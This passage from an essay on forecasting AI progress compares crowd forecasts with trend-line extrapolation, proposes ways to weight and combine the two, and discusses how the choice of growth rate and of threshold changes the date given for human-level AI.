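If a crowd only matches a trend line, its forecasts take far more work without being more accurate. At the pace of the expert panel's first surveys, 300 respondents answering every month would spend about 2,600 hours a year, roughly one and a half full-time jobs. Goel and colleagues argue that accuracy gains of a few percent are unlikely to matter in most policy and business decisions, where other uncertainties are larger.

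A crowd can be cheap, though. For one football season, Goel and colleagues paid 100 people online three cents per prediction, about $3 a game. When they used only the predictions people said they were confident in, the crowd's typical error on the probability of a home win was 0.47, compared with 0.46 for the betting markets. The crowd's probabilities were less well calibrated, but combining a trend forecast with a small crowd like this would cost very little.

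The greater danger may be that a crowd's forecast looks like independent confirmation of the trend it copied. If n people make equally large errors and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the errors of 300 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts is about as accurate as averaging those of two independent forecasters. If all 300 have read the same article about time horizons, their median may be little more reliable than the article. Agreement between experts and superforecasters can also seem significant when both groups have extended the same published trend line. If the crowd's members treat this agreement as evidence, their stated uncertainty may be too small.

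### How to run forecasting questions better

Organisers should publish a trend baseline alongside every question that has a usable data series, including the data and the rule used to extend it. Readers could then see at once whether the crowd expects the trend to continue. When a question has no usable series, organisers should say so instead of making up a trend line.

Organisers should also ask forecasters how far they depart from the baseline. For Cybench in 2025, they could have asked, "The trend gives 66%. How far above or below that do you expect the score to be, and why?" The crowd's median of 62% would have been a departure of minus 4 points, which was in the wrong direction because the actual score was 82%. Over many questions, organisers could learn which reasons for departing from the trend tend to be good. The departures would also provide the information that Tetlock and colleagues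 recommend using when forecasters know different things.

People who see the trend before forecasting may anchor on it and stop looking for other evidence. To test for this, organisers can collect one forecast before revealing the trend and another afterwards. They can also hide the trend from a random half of the forecasters. If seeing the trend moves forecasts closer to it without making them more accurate, organisers should stop showing it before people answer.

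The published forecast could then combine the crowd and the trend according to their past accuracy. Equal weights are a sensible start. Goel and colleagues cite a review of forecasting research which found that simple ways of combining forecasts often work about as well as complex ones. As results come in, an analyst can move gradually from equal weights towards the weight that the encompassing test suggests:

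crowd's weight = (n × w + k × 0.5) / (n + k).

Here n is the number of resolved questions, w is the estimate from the test, and a larger k makes the weight change more slowly. With k = 20, the invented example above would give the crowd a weight of 0.48 after six questions. If w were still 0.40 after 60 questions, the weight would fall to 0.43. Revenue, compute and benchmark scores should have separate weights once there are enough results, because the crowds' errors on them have differed so much.

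Combining the crowd and trend forecasts won't always beat using the better one alone. On the four percentage benchmarks from 2025, an equal average of the two missed by 11.5 points, compared with 10.1 for the crowd and 13.3 for the trend. A reader who didn't know in advance which forecast would do better could still have used the average to avoid the trend's larger error.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

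If crowds couldn't beat a trend line on next year's benchmark scores, that would be a reason to trust them less on when human-level AI will arrive. Forecasters get quick feedback on benchmarks and can look up a great deal of data. If their judgment adds nothing there, they need other evidence that it helps on a harder question. LeCompte reports that in Tetlock's research, people who were better at short-term forecasts were also better at long-term ones.

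Tetlock and colleagues found a similar pattern when they scored forecasts over periods of up to 25 years. Some forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, predicted which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and others, made in 1997, predicted which borders would change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster with time on borders, where expertise had given no advantage in the shorter-range forecasts. The samples were small, and the researchers chose topics that change slowly, so the pattern may not apply to AI.

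A failure on measured quantities still wouldn't show that a crowd's date for human-level AI is wrong, or that a trend line would give a better one. No data series measures human-level AI directly. Someone has to decide what level of a measurable quantity would be enough, and the trend has nothing to do with that decision. Suppose one person thinks human-level AI requires an 80% time horizon of a working month (167 hours), and another thinks it requires a working year (2,000 hours). Starting from the April 2026 record of 1.5 hours, they would get these dates:

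| Time horizon required | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | April 2030 | July 2028 |
| One working year | May 2032 | October 2029 |

The choice of growth rate changes the date by 20 to 31 months, and the choice of threshold changes it by 14 to 25. Time horizons measured in the coming years will show which growth rate was closer, but not which threshold was right. A crowd could forecast the time horizon badly and be right about the threshold, or the reverse.

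The direction of a crowd's errors about AI progress might carry over to its dates for human-level AI more reliably than the size of those errors. If forecasters consistently expect AI to improve too slowly and base their dates on that expectation, the dates will tend to be too late. An analyst could replace the forecasters' assumed growth rate with a better one and keep their threshold for human-level AI. This only works if organisers ask for both the growth rate and the threshold, and most surveys collect only the date.

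Crowds have forecast events better than their results on numerical trends might suggest. The Good Judgment Project won a US intelligence community forecasting tournament with more than 200 questions on subjects such as oil prices and changes of government. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best methods for combining forecasts gave the eventual outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. A rule that always predicted no change might also have scored well, so this figure alone doesn't show how much the forecasters' judgment added. The outcomes were also known within a short time, and many of the questions were about familiar kinds of events.

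Researchers can test one part of a long-range forecast before the outcome is known by checking whether its probabilities are consistent with each other. Tetlock and colleagues note that a constant, independent risk of 1% a year compounds to 63.4% over a century. Similarly, someone who thinks human-level AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, should give it about a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. Someone who answers 5% or 50% instead has made a mistake, regardless of when human-level AI arrives.
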